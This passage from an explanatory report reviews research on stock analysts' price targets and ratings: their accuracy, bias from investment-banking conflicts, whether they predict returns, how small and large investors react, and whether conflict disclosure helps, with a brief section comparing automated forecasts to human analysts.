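Both sets of findings can be right. If banking pressure adds five percentage points to an affiliated analyst's implied return, the $120 target becomes $125. In the random-walk example, the chance of meeting the target at the end of the year falls from 32% to 28%, and the chance of touching it at some point during the year falls from 62% to 54%. The average miss rises only from $33 to $35.

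A $2 difference is very hard to detect when individual errors range from nothing to $50 or more. A simple comparison would need about 2,200 independent targets in each group for a four-in-five chance of detecting it. With 1,000 reports split evenly between affiliated and unaffiliated analysts, the chance is only about one in four. Measuring optimism takes far less data, because researchers can compare targets directly without waiting for the share price. If honest targets for the same company have a standard deviation of 18 points, about 200 in each group would be enough to detect a five-point gap.

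Kerl's test may also have missed the effect of banking pressure because it adjusted for how far each target was from the current price. If banking pressure makes targets less accurate by raising them, comparing only targets equally far above the current price removes most of that effect.

The accuracy studies are therefore weak evidence that affiliation is harmless, but better evidence that any harm is small compared with the ordinary errors in price targets.

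Arand and Kerl found some indication that shares in companies with ties to the analysts' bank tended to earn lower risk-adjusted returns than other shares. If so, better performance would not justify affiliated analysts' higher targets, and those targets would have been too high by a wider margin. This evidence is tentative and comes from a single bank.

Charalambous and colleagues also found that affiliated analysts were less optimistic at brokers that employed more women as analysts. An increase of 7.7 percentage points in the share of women was associated with a reduction in optimism of 4% to 12% of its average level. The pattern held for male analysts too, and for analysts whose employer's mix changed because of a merger. An effect of workplace culture fits better with pressure, or with habits that analysts pick up from each other, than with the idea that affiliated analysts are optimistic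 only because companies hire the banks that like them most. In that case, it isn't obvious why their colleagues would matter. Brokers that hire more women may differ in other ways, though the merger evidence makes this less of a worry.

### How much of the error incentives explain

The published averages allow a rough upper limit. In Bradshaw and colleagues' data, targets were 15 points too high on average and the absolute error was 45%. If the errors follow a bell curve, their standard deviation must be about 54 points. Removing the whole 15-point bias would then reduce the average miss only from 45% to about 43%. In terms of squared errors, the bias accounts for

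15² / (15² + 54²) = 225 / 3,141 = 7%.

Real errors are lopsided, because a share's price can triple but can't fall by more than 100%, so these figures are approximate. But even if conflicts of interest caused all of the average optimism, eliminating them would leave more than nine-tenths of the squared error.

Conflicts of interest are not the only reason price targets are missed. In *Understanding the Determinants of Analyst Target Price Implied Returns*, Dechow and You (2020) tested four sets of factors that might explain why analysts expect much higher returns from some shares than from others: the returns the shares went on to earn, mistakes about the companies' finances, mistakes about how much extra return risky shares provide, and biases from analysts' incentives. All four explained some of the variation, mistakes about risk the most, but together they accounted for just under a quarter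 of it.

If the four contributions simply add up, incentives explain at most about an eighth of the variation, since they matter less than the mistakes about risk. That share covers every incentive in the model, not only banking. LeCompte, in *Why Analysts Miss Targets?*, summarises a 2013 draft of the study, in which analysts were especially optimistic about companies raising money and about heavily traded shares. The first pattern suggests an incentive to win banking business, and the second an incentive to earn trading commissions.

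The true figure could be higher than an eighth. An analyst under pressure may inflate the growth forecast, which the model would count as a mistake about the company's finances. The amount of money a company raises is also only a rough measure of the pressure its analysts face, and rough measures tend to understate an effect. Finally, a comparison between shares can't detect optimism that raises every target equally.

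That shared optimism is substantial. In the 2013 draft, which covered 1999 to 2011, the average target implied a return of 22.7%, but the shares returned 9.3%. That return is fairly normal, so a bad market can't explain the whole gap. The absolute error of these averages was 41.8%, only slightly below the 45% that Bradshaw and colleagues found for individual targets. The samples aren't identical, but averaging several analysts' targets seems to remove little of the error, so most of it must come from events that none of them foresaw.

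Comparing countries is one way to study the optimism that analysts share. In *The Effects of Analyst‐Country Institutions on Biased Research*, Bradshaw, Huang and Tan (2019) used the fact that analysts often live in a different country from the companies they cover. They found that analysts in countries with stronger institutions, such as investor protection and law enforcement, set less optimistic targets. Honest mistakes shouldn't depend much on these institutions, so the finding suggests that some of the optimism serves analysts' own interests. It doesn't show which interests, and countries with stronger institutions may also train analysts differently.

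Investment banking isn't the only possible reason for inflated targets. *Strategic Distortions in Analyst Target Prices* reports that targets are more inflated when hedge funds and other short-term investors own a lot of the company, because those investors gain from a temporarily high price. Analysts in that study inflated their targets but not their earnings forecasts, which investors can check more easily. Separating research from investment banking would not remove this incentive to please investors.

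No study has measured how much of the error in price targets comes from banking alone. The evidence suggests a few percent at most, and the rest is mainly the unpredictability of share prices. However, a small part of the error can be expensive. For someone who buys shares in 50 companies, many of the random misses cancel out. If the misses were unrelated, their standard deviation would shrink from 54 points for one company's shares to about 8 for the portfolio, but an average bias of 15 points would remain.

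## Whether targets and rating changes predict returns

Price targets can help an investor choose between shares even if they are inaccurate, as long as the shares with the highest implied returns go on to do better than the others.

| Share | Target | Price after 12 months | Target too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $150 | $115 | $35 |
| B | $130 | $105 | $25 |
| C | $110 | $95 | $15 |

All three targets were much too high, but an investor who bought A instead of C earned 20 percentage points more. Taking $25 off every target would make them more accurate without changing their order, so shared optimism does no harm here. But the ranking fails if analysts are most optimistic about the worst shares. If A had ended the year at $90, investors who followed the ranking would have bought the worst of the three.

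A change in a target can also give investors new information. If an analyst cuts A's target from $170 to $150, the cut may be informative even though $150 is still far too high.

When an analyst changes a rating or price target, the price move on the day of publication mostly benefits people who already own the share or who trade within minutes. Anyone who reads the report that evening can earn only the later return, which researchers call drift.

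### Returns after a rating change

Womack (1996), in *Do Brokerage Analysts' Recommendations Have Investment Value?*, studied new buy and sell ratings from major US brokers. Share prices moved a lot when the ratings came out, even though few of the ratings coincided with new public information. After the initial move, shares with new buy ratings gained another 2.4% on average, but the gains soon stopped. Shares with new sell ratings lost another 9.1% on average over six months.

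Investors had evidently underreacted to the sell ratings. One possible reason is the cost of short selling, which means borrowing a share and selling it in the hope of buying it back for less. If short selling is expensive, a price can stay too high for months. The sell ratings were most useful to investors who already owned the share, because they could avoid the loss just by selling it, but brokers issued very few of these ratings.

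The drift may since have disappeared. Gocek (2016), in *Can Analysts Pick Stocks for the Long-Run?*, summarises research by Altinkilic, Hansen and Ye on rating changes from 2003 to 2010, which found that later returns were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The three researchers examined changes in trading costs as a main explanation. Traders won't act on an expected drift of 1.5% if buying and reselling a share costs 2%, but if it costs 0.2%, they will compete for the drift until it is gone. A reader who trades a day late could therefore gain nothing, even if analysts' news is as good as it was in Womack's data.

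The direction of a rating change helps predict returns, as does the rating itself. Barber, Lehavy and Trueman, in *Ratings Changes, Levels, and Analysts’ Recommendations*, compared shares upgraded to buy with shares downgraded to buy from strong buy. The upgraded shares did better by 2.7 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) a day. For hold ratings, the difference was 1.4 basis points. If these differences lasted 250 trading days, they would add up to about 7 and 3.5 percentage points before trading costs.

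### How much of the move comes from the analyst

Analysts often change a rating just after a company reports its results, so researchers can easily mistake the market's reaction to the results for a reaction to the rating change. Loh and Stulz (2010), in *When are Analyst Recommendation Changes Influential?*, tested how much this matters, using US ratings from 1994 to 2006. They measured each share's abnormal return over two days, then removed the days with other news. Their results for one-level downgrades are below.

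| Downgrades included | Average two-day abnormal return |
|---|---|
| All | −3.6% |
| Excluding those around quarterly earnings announcements | −3.0% |
| Also excluding those around the company's own earnings guidance | −1.9% |
| Also excluding days when several analysts issued ratings | −1.6% |

More than half of the apparent effect disappears. The last step may remove too much, though, because a striking downgrade can prompt other analysts to publish the same day, and this filter would then delete the most important calls.

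Loh and Stulz also asked how often a single rating change moves a price enough for investors to notice. They called a change influential if the price moved in the expected direction by more than

1.96 × √2 × *σ*,

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the share's daily returns after removing the effect of market-wide movements. The √2 is there because the return covers two days. For a share with a *σ* of 2%, the price has to move by more than 5.5%.

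Only 11.7% of upgrades and downgrades passed this test. If returns followed a bell curve, about 2.5% would have passed by luck. Actual returns are extreme more often than a bell curve predicts, so luck probably accounts for somewhat more than 2.5%, but not for the full 11.7%. About a quarter of analysts never had an influential rating change.

Some rating changes are followed by large price moves. When Kenneth Bruce of Merrill Lynch downgraded the mortgage lender Countrywide in August 2007, its shares fell 13% in a day. Citigroup fell 6.9% on 1 November 2007, when Meredith Whitney of CIBC World Markets downgraded it, although other analysts had published similar arguments in the preceding weeks. An analyst's reputation seems to matter, as being an All-Star raised the chance of an influential change by 3.8 percentage points. Moving away from the consensus raised it by 2.7 points.

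### What a new target adds

Brav and Lehavy (2003) found that share prices react to changes in price targets even after accounting for changes in ratings and earnings forecasts published at the same time. Investors reacted more strongly to new targets after the US rules of 2002.

*How does the concurrent release of target prices and earnings forecasts affect...* compares rating changes that analysts published alone with those they published alongside price targets or earnings forecasts. It cites Kecskés, Michaely and Womack (2017), in which upgrades accompanied by a revised earnings forecast raised share prices by 3.64%, against 2.21% for other upgrades. Downgrades lowered prices by 5.06% with a revised forecast and 1.77% without one. The later paper adds price targets to this comparison. Prices moved most when a rating change came with both a target and an earnings forecast, and adding only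 a target increased the move more than adding only a forecast.

Oddly, the targets in those complete reports were less accurate than targets published with a rating change but no earnings forecast. Investors may have been responding to the target's direction or the reasoning behind it without believing the number, or they may have been mistaken.

Bradshaw (2002), which the same study cites, suggests that analysts also sometimes withhold a target that wouldn't support their rating. A buy rating without a target therefore deserves some suspicion.

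After downgrades, any further drift was short-lived. There was some drift after upgrades that came with an earnings forecast, and more when the upgrade also came with a price target.

### Ranking companies within an industry

The best evidence that price targets help predict returns comes from comparing similar companies. Da and Schaumburg (2011), in *Relative valuation and analyst target price forecasts*, ranked shares within each industry by the returns implied by price targets from 1997 to 2004. The rankings helped predict returns, but the targets themselves were much less informative about what a share was worth.

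Suppose analysts' targets are 30 points too high for every oil company and 10 points too high for every software company. A ranking of the whole market by these targets would favor oil companies because of the larger error, but a ranking of oil companies against each other would be unaffected. Analysts usually specialize in one industry, so they may know which oil company is better run without knowing where the oil price is going.

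Forecasting broad market movements seems to be hard. The website that carries LeCompte's *Finding a Use for Analyst Price Targets?* has scored 1,206 predictions by 42 well-known market commentators since 2022. By 19 November 2026, 41% of them had been right. Someone who always predicted that shares would rise would have been right 62% of the time.

In an earlier draft, Da and Schaumburg measured the effect in the large companies of the S&P 500. Buying the shares with the highest implied returns in each sector and selling short those with the lowest earned 1.95% a month from 1999 to 2004, after adjusting for risk. According to LeCompte, that return was before trading costs, most of it came in the first month, and it depended on rebuilding the portfolio every month and giving each sector equal weight.

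Trading this much is expensive. Suppose an investor holds $100 of shares, has sold another $100 short, and replaces 80% of both each month. Each side then requires $80 of purchases and $80 of sales, for a total of $320 in trades. If each trade costs 0.25% of its value, the monthly cost is $0.80, which leaves $1.15 of the $1.95 profit. A cost of 0.61% would use up the whole profit. The published paper concludes that trading costs alone can't easily explain the returns. That is believable for big companies but less so for small ones, where the draft found the strategy worked best.

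Part of the profit was also payment for buying from large funds that had to sell in a hurry. Such sales push a share's price down for a few weeks. The target doesn't change, so the implied return rises, and whoever buys the share profits as the price recovers. In that case the analyst hasn't predicted anything, and the target is only a fixed point for measuring how far the price has moved.

Later work supports judging price targets against comparable ones. Livnat, Segal and Tang (2025), in *Analyst Strong Views and Market Reactions*, ranked shares by the return each price target implied within an analyst's own list of companies, which removes the effect of that analyst's usual optimism. Prices of shares at the top or bottom of the ranking reacted more strongly and drifted further afterwards.

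Price targets still need heavy discounting. Green, Hand and Sikochi found in 2022 that each dollar of undervaluation implied by analysts' targets predicted only 16 to 18 cents of extra return. Targets that implied a share was overvalued had no predictive value.

### High targets for overpriced shares

Ranking the whole market by implied return works much less well. In *Analysts and Anomalies*, Engelberg, McLean and Pontiff (2019) compared targets from 1999 to 2017 with 125 "anomalies", which are characteristics that have predicted share returns in past research. For example, shares that have recently risen tend to keep rising for a while, and companies that issue a lot of new shares tend to do badly. For each company, they counted the favorable signs and subtracted the unfavorable ones.

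| Companies, by anomaly score | Average implied return | Average actual return |
|---|---|---|
| Worst fifth | 45% | 9% |
| Best fifth | 33% | 16% |

Analysts expected the most from the companies that went on to do worst. This is the kind of error that spoils a ranking.

Banking business doesn't seem to be the main cause. Engelberg and colleagues repeated the test on companies that had not raised unusually large amounts of outside money, bought another company or spun one off in either the previous or the following year. Banks had little to gain from these companies in the near term, yet analysts still set higher targets, relative to the share price, for those with worse scores. All-Star analysts did the same. A bank could be hoping for a deal several years away, but it would be surprising if that influenced targets as much as an imminent deal.

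Analysts are slow to update their targets, which explains some of the pattern. When a share price falls and the target doesn't, the implied return rises just as the falling price becomes an unfavorable sign. Among companies whose median target had changed in the past month, the relationship was about half as strong. Analysts did eventually respond to the signs. When a company had ten more favorable signs than unfavorable ones, its median target rose by about 0.6% on average the next month, and the score still predicted small increases a year later.

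Not all of this was avoidable. Researchers found many of the anomalies by searching past returns and published some of them long after the first targets in the sample, so an analyst in 2000 couldn't have read about those. Analysts improved as the research became better known. Early in the sample, a company with a score of −10 had an implied return about 24 percentage points higher than one with a score of +10. By the end, the gap had narrowed to about 12 points but was still in the wrong direction.

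These results are compatible with Da and Schaumburg's. Da and Schaumburg compared companies in the same industry and found that most of the profit came within a month, while Engelberg and colleagues compared companies of every kind over a year. The companies at the top of a market-wide ranking are largely troubled ones whose prices have collapsed.

### When analysts disagree

Most people who look up a price target online see the consensus, usually the average of all current targets. One slow analyst can distort it badly. Suppose four analysts have targets of $120 on a share that then falls from $100 to $60. Three cut their targets to $70, and the fourth leaves the old one in place. The average is now $82.50, which implies a return of 38%. Without the stale target, the average would be $70 and the implied return 17%.

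In *Consensus Analyst Target Prices*, Palley, Steffen and Zhang (2019) studied whether price targets predict returns, using 465,797 monthly observations of US companies from July 1999 to June 2018. They left out companies with fewer than four analysts and shares below $5. They ranked shares by the return implied by the consensus target alone and divided them into tenths. Each of the bottom eight tenths earned about 11% over the next year. The top tenth, with an average implied return of 82%, earned 4.6%.

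They then sorted the shares by how much analysts disagreed, and ranked each group by implied return.

| Next year's return | Tenth with lowest implied returns | Tenth with highest implied returns | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts agree most | 9.1% | 11.5% | 2.4 points |
| Analysts disagree most | 9.4% | −0.2% | −9.5 points |

A high consensus target was followed by a small gain when analysts agreed and a large loss when they disagreed. After adjusting for market movements and four other common influences on returns, the loss when analysts disagreed (bottom row) was still about 1.3% a month, but the gain when they agreed (top row) could have been due to chance.

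The published version, *The Effect of Dispersion on the Informativeness of Consensus Analyst Target Prices*, attributes the effect to some analysts' incentives to leave their targets unchanged after bad news. This fits earlier evidence that analysts delay downgrades. But when Palley and colleagues used only targets from the latest month or two, the effect shrank but did not disappear. Genuine disagreement may explain the remainder. If short selling is difficult, pessimists can avoid a stock but can't easily bet against it, so optimists set the price and tend to overpay.

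Buying the high-target shares that analysts agreed on and shorting the ones they disagreed on would have earned nearly 12% a year before costs. An investor would struggle to earn all of that, because the poor returns occurred only among shares that many people were already selling short, which are often expensive to borrow. Investors don't need to borrow the shares to avoid them, so the finding is more useful as a warning than as a trading strategy.

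The free websites that Palley and colleagues checked in 2019 didn't show how much analysts disagreed, but readers could sometimes get a hint by comparing sites. On 9 May 2019, when FedEx traded at $178.78, Yahoo! Finance listed its consensus target as $208.48 and MSN Money listed it as $201.00, apparently because one used the average and the other the median. In the four-analyst example, the average is $82.50 and the median is $70, and a gap that wide suggests that an analyst's target is out of date.

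### Analysts without banking business

If banking pressure makes advice worse, analysts who don't face it should give better advice. LeCompte's *Trust Me, It's a Great Stock* summarises a 2004 paper by Michael Cliff on US ratings from 1994 to 2003. Cliff counted analysts as independent if their firm had no banking relationship with the rated company from a year before the rating to two years after.

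Shares that conflicted analysts rated buy did significantly worse than the market, while those that independent analysts rated buy roughly matched it. LeCompte reports that banking conflicts are the most likely explanation. This is less convincing because shares that conflicted analysts rated hold or sell also did worse than the market, so these companies did badly whatever their rating. Cliff counts an analyst as conflicted if the company became a banking client up to two years later, and companies that sell new shares tend to have poor returns afterwards. Some of the gap may therefore come from the kind of company involved.

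Independent analysts didn't show much skill either. The shares they had rated sell did better than any other group in Cliff's study.

Barber, Lehavy and Trueman (2007), in *Comparing the stock recommendation performance of investment banks and independent research firms*, compared ratings from 1996 to mid-2003. Buy ratings from independent firms beat those from investment banks by 3.1 basis points a day, or almost 8 percentage points a year. Most of the gap arose after the Nasdaq index peaked in March 2000, and it was concentrated in companies that had recently sold shares. Banks seem to have been reluctant to downgrade clients in a falling market, although the poor returns that usually follow share sales could also explain part of the gap.

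The banks' hold and sell ratings outperformed those of independent firms by 1.8 basis points a day. That makes sense if a bank publishes a negative opinion only when the evidence is overwhelming. Independent firms did better on buy ratings during a crash, when leaving an old rating in place did the most damage, but they weren't better at judging companies in general.

### Automated analysts

Coleman, Merkley and Pacelli (2022), in *Human versus Machine*, studied "robo-analysts", firms that produce ratings largely by software, which has no bonus or manager to influence it. Robo-analysts' ratings were more evenly divided among buy, hold and sell than those of human analysts, and their buy ratings earned higher returns. Share prices reacted less to their ratings than to human analysts' ratings. Investors seem to have largely ignored them, which would have left more profit for anyone who followed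 them.

Cao, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (*From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, 2024) trained a machine-learning model on company filings, industry data and economic indicators, and compared its 12-month forecasts with analysts' price targets. The model's forecast was closer to the actual price somewhat more than half the time. Analysts did better with companies in financial distress or with many intangible assets, such as patents and brands, and combining the two kinds of forecast worked better than using the model alone.

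A small majority of wins doesn't require any insight into companies. In the track record from 2000 to 2009, targets were 15 points too high on average, and the errors had a standard deviation of about 54 points. A rule that took 15 points off every target would beat the original whenever the target was more than 7.5 points too high. If the errors follow a bell curve, that happens in

Φ((15 − 7.5)/54) = Φ(0.139) = 56% of cases.

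Much of a machine's advantage over human analysts could therefore come from lacking their optimistic bias. That part of the error is avoidable, but we can't use the comparison to work out how much of it banking causes. Analysts can also be optimistic because they want to earn trading commissions, keep access to managers or believe in a company they have followed for years, and none of these motives affects a machine.

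Both studies used systems that predate today's large language models, which may well do better. Testing that on old data is difficult because a model's training text from 2026 may include how a company's shares performed in 2024. Avoiding this problem requires forecasts recorded before the outcome, along with analysts' targets from the same day. For 12-month targets, the test takes a year.

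## How investors respond to conflicted advice

Biased research makes investors overpay only if some of them take it too literally. To find out who does, researchers have examined who buys and sells after analysts publish. Most of this work concerns ratings, not price targets.

### Who buys on a buy rating

Stock exchange records show the size and price of each trade but not who made it, so Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Are small investors naive about incentives?*, used trade size to infer whether the trader was an individual or an institution. In a fuller draft, *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?* (2004), they attributed trades below $20,000 to individuals and trades above $50,000 to institutions, and ignored those in between.

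Every trade has a buyer and a seller, so they also had to work out which side wanted to trade immediately. If dealers will buy a share at $49.90 and sell it at $50.10, a buyer probably started a trade at $50.10. For each group, they subtracted the number of trades started by sellers from the number started by buyers, then divided by the total. With 60 trades started by buyers and 40 by sellers, the result is 0.2. They then compared this figure with the same share's normal level that year.

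The main sample covered ratings of companies on the New York Stock Exchange from February 1994 to July 2001. The table shows how traders reacted to ratings from unaffiliated analysts.

| Rating | Large traders | Small traders |
|---|---|---|
| Strong buy | Bought | Bought about twice as strongly |
| Buy | No clear reaction | Bought |
| Hold | Sold | No clear reaction |
| Sell or strong sell | Sold | Sold |

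Large traders traded as if each favorable or neutral rating were one level lower. They discounted favorable ratings from affiliated analysts even further, and didn't buy even when those analysts issued a strong buy. Small traders took ratings literally, and bought as readily on a buy rating from an affiliated analyst as on one from any other analyst.

Individuals may not have known which analysts were affiliated, since checking takes time, but this wouldn't explain why they took ratings in general at face value when fewer than 5% were sells. They could also have easily avoided the problem by relying on the 105 of 382 brokers in the data that never underwrote a share offering. If anything, small traders reacted less to these brokers' buy ratings than to other buy ratings, though the difference was only marginally significant.

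Another possibility is that small traders buy simply because a rating draws their attention to a share. *Analyze this* (2006), from the W. P. Carey School of Business, describes a study by Mikhail, Walther and Willis in which small traders tended to buy whether the analyst's opinion was good or bad. Attention can't fully explain Malmendier and Shanthikumar's results, though, because the small traders in their study bought after buy ratings but not after holds.

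Small traders became more skeptical after the scandals. After Merrill Lynch settled with New York in May 2002, they began selling after hold ratings and buying on the advice of brokers that did no underwriting. Information about banking ties had been available for years, so investors may have learned more from the embarrassing emails than from the earlier disclosures. This evidence is weaker than the main results because institutions were increasingly splitting large orders into small ones, so small trades became a poorer guide to what individuals were doing.

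### What it cost to follow the ratings

Malmendier and Shanthikumar estimated that shares with buy or strong buy ratings from affiliated analysts had an abnormal return of −18.2% over the next year. The return was −3.7% when those ratings came from unaffiliated analysts and −0.2% when they came from analysts at brokers that never underwrote.

The 18% figure probably exaggerates the harm. The calculation assumed that shares would keep beating the market by as much as they had in the year or so before the rating, and analysts often recommend shares that have recently risen. A share that had beaten the market by 20 percentage points and then matched it would count as a loss of about 20%.

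A fairer comparison in the same draft covers only companies that had recently sold shares. Over a year, following affiliated analysts' ratings returned 11.5%, following unaffiliated analysts' ratings returned 13.8%, and buying all the companies returned 15.8%. On this evidence, investors gave up about two percentage points a year by following affiliated rather than unaffiliated analysts, and at least two by following either group instead of buying all the companies.

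### How the market can discount advice that individuals believe

Agrawal and Chen concluded from share-price reactions that the market as a whole discounts ratings to account for conflicts of interest. This can be true even if individual investors take the ratings at face value.

Studies of prices and studies of trades can reach different conclusions about conflicted advice and both be right. Suppose a share is worth $100, and a conflicted analyst convinces individuals that it is worth $110. Institutions know it is worth $100 and sell to them, and the price settles at $101. A study of prices would find that the market ignored nine-tenths of the exaggeration, while a study of trades would find that individuals believed all of it.

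The individuals in this example overpay by 1%, not 10%, because selling by skeptical institutions holds the price down. If institutions own few shares to sell and short selling is expensive, the price could rise much closer to $110. Individuals are therefore at greater risk in companies owned mostly by individuals, where Ljungqvist and colleagues found that analysts also tend to be more favorable.

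### Ratings and forecasts from the same analyst

In *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?* (2014), Malmendier and Shanthikumar examined whether analysts believed the favorable ratings they published. Affiliated analysts were more optimistic than other analysts in their ratings but not in their earnings forecasts.

An analyst who was sincerely optimistic about a company would presumably be optimistic in both the rating and the forecast. An analyst who wanted to please a client without annoying fund managers would do better to praise the company in the rating, which individual investors follow, and keep the forecast realistic, because fund managers use forecasts and can soon check them. The client may not mind a modest forecast either, because it is easier to beat.

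This is decent evidence that affiliated analysts act strategically, but not proof. An analyst can honestly expect a company to have an ordinary year and then a very good decade, and affiliated analysts did forecast faster long-term growth. It is also unclear whether price targets work more like forecasts or ratings. Readers can check them within about a year, as with forecasts, but individual investors can also use them, as with ratings, to judge whether a share looks cheap.

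### Losses in the enforcement cases

De Franco, Lu and Vasvari (2007), in *Wealth Transfer Effects of Analysts' Misleading Behavior*, studied companies named in the Global Settlement during the periods for which investors could claim compensation, so they did not have to guess analysts' motives. The sample contained 50 such periods at 46 companies, and about half of the periods lasted roughly three months. The shares fell by an average of 32% during the 50 periods.

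De Franco and colleagues attributed trades of fewer than 1,000 shares to individuals and trades of more than 10,000 to institutions. To calculate each group's gains or losses, they multiplied its net purchases on each day by the change in the share price from that day to the end of the period. For example, if individuals bought 1,000 more shares than they sold on a day when the price was $20, and the price was $14 at the end of the period, they lost $6,000.

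By this measure, individuals lost $2.2 billion and institutions lost $845 million, even though institutions did more of the trading. Adjusting for the fall in the wider market reduces these losses only slightly, to about $2.0 billion and $762 million.

Institutional ownership fell by an average of 4.8 percentage points, but did not fall at similar companies with similar ratings. In 16 of the episodes, investigators had found analysts privately giving institutions a more negative view than the one they published. Institutional ownership fell by 10.7 points in those cases, which suggests that the private warnings were useful to the institutions.

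It is harder to say how much the misleading reports themselves cost individuals. In the first three months of the misleading periods, small traders' net purchases averaged about 1.5% of the trading that De Franco and colleagues measured, up only slightly from about 1.3% in the three months before. Institutions changed their behavior more, because they started to sell. De Franco and colleagues suggest that individuals may have been following earlier favorable ratings, but they may instead have been buying because the shares had fallen and looked cheap. The $2.2 billion therefore estimates what individuals lost on their trades during the misleading periods, not what honest research would have saved them.

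Individuals and institutions both lost money in total, although De Franco and colleagues describe the result as a transfer of wealth from individuals to institutions. When they scaled the results by company size, institutions' average gain was indistinguishable from zero, so there is much stronger evidence that individuals lost money than that anyone profited.

These were also extreme cases that regulators picked after a crash. De Franco and colleagues cite a broader study by Iskoz (2003), who used institutions' reported shareholdings and concluded that individuals did not lose money by following analysts' advice. Individuals could have lost heavily on the 46 technology stocks without losing much on analysts' advice in general.

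Analysts may favor institutional investors even when no banking business is involved. Hirshleifer, Shi and Wu (2024), in *Do Sell-Side Analysts Say “Buy” While Whispering “Sell”?*, studied cases in China in which an analyst told the public to buy a share while fund managers connected to the analyst sold it. These managers were more likely to vote for the analyst in a star-analyst competition. They could have sold for their own reasons, but the votes suggest that the analyst had helped them in some way.

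### Disclosure in the laboratory

Regulators often respond to conflicts by requiring disclosure. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah note in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure. In theory, readers who know about a conflict can correct for it.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, used jars of coins to test how people respond to conflicted advice. One participant, the estimator, saw each jar briefly from a distance and guessed its value. Another, the adviser, could examine the jar closely and suggested a figure to the estimator. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, but others earned more when the estimator guessed high, much as a bank gains when investors think highly of its client. The experimenters told some of the estimators with conflicted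 advisers how their adviser was paid.

| Adviser's pay depended on | Average advice | Average guess | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | $16.48 | $14.21 | $2.27 |
| A high guess, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 | $3.35 |
| A high guess, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.02 |

Disclosure made estimators more skeptical, and they took an extra $2.67 off the advice. But advisers had added $4.00, so the estimates still went up. The estimators mistakenly corrected for the bias they would have expected without disclosure, when disclosure had made the bias worse.

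Cain and colleagues offer two reasons for the advisers' behavior. An adviser who expects the listener to subtract a few dollars can strategically add them in advance. Advisers may also feel morally freer to exaggerate once the listener has had fair warning.

A follow-up paper, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), found support for both mechanisms. It also found that showing people biased and unbiased advice side by side helped. With only a warning, people know that a number is too high but not by how much, and a second number gives them some idea of how far to correct it.

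The effect on advisers has held up better than the effect on listeners. Sah repeated part of the follow-up in 2019, and FORRT's catalog of replications records the attempt as successful in its entry *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. But Sah found little or no evidence that disclosure made listeners guess higher, become less accurate or discount more, which agreed with the 2011 results. It is safer to conclude that disclosure can make advice more biased and doesn't reliably protect recipients than that it usually leaves them worse off.

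Other experiments have found that disclosure helps. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) review the disagreement and argue that disclosure works best when an experiment makes it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain has a stake in this argument because he co-wrote the coin-jar study, but the argument is reasonable, since disclosing a banking tie doesn't reveal whether the analyst believes the price target.

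### From coin jars to research reports

Analysts should be less prone to exaggerate than people in a laboratory who advise strangers about coins, because analysts have much more to lose. An analyst's targets stay on record under the analyst's name, fund managers vote on the analyst's work, and readers can check what rival analysts think.

Other differences make disclosure less useful in practice. The estimators were given one short fact, whereas a research report may disclose its banking ties in several pages of small print. An analyst also can't avoid the conflict by behaving well, because the bank decides whether to seek a company's business. By contrast, some doctors seem to have responded to disclosure laws by refusing small payments from drug companies. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) cites research on US states that published such payments, in which payments fell for doctors who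 accepted less than $100 but rose for those who accepted more. The rise is closer to what the coin-jar experiment would lead us to expect.

The US rules of 2002 included disclosure of banking ties, so they offer a rough test of whether the laboratory effect holds for analysts. If that effect had dominated, affiliated analysts should have become more optimistic relative to others. Kadan and colleagues found the opposite for favorable ratings, though the rules' other restrictions could have hidden a small increase in optimism caused by disclosure.
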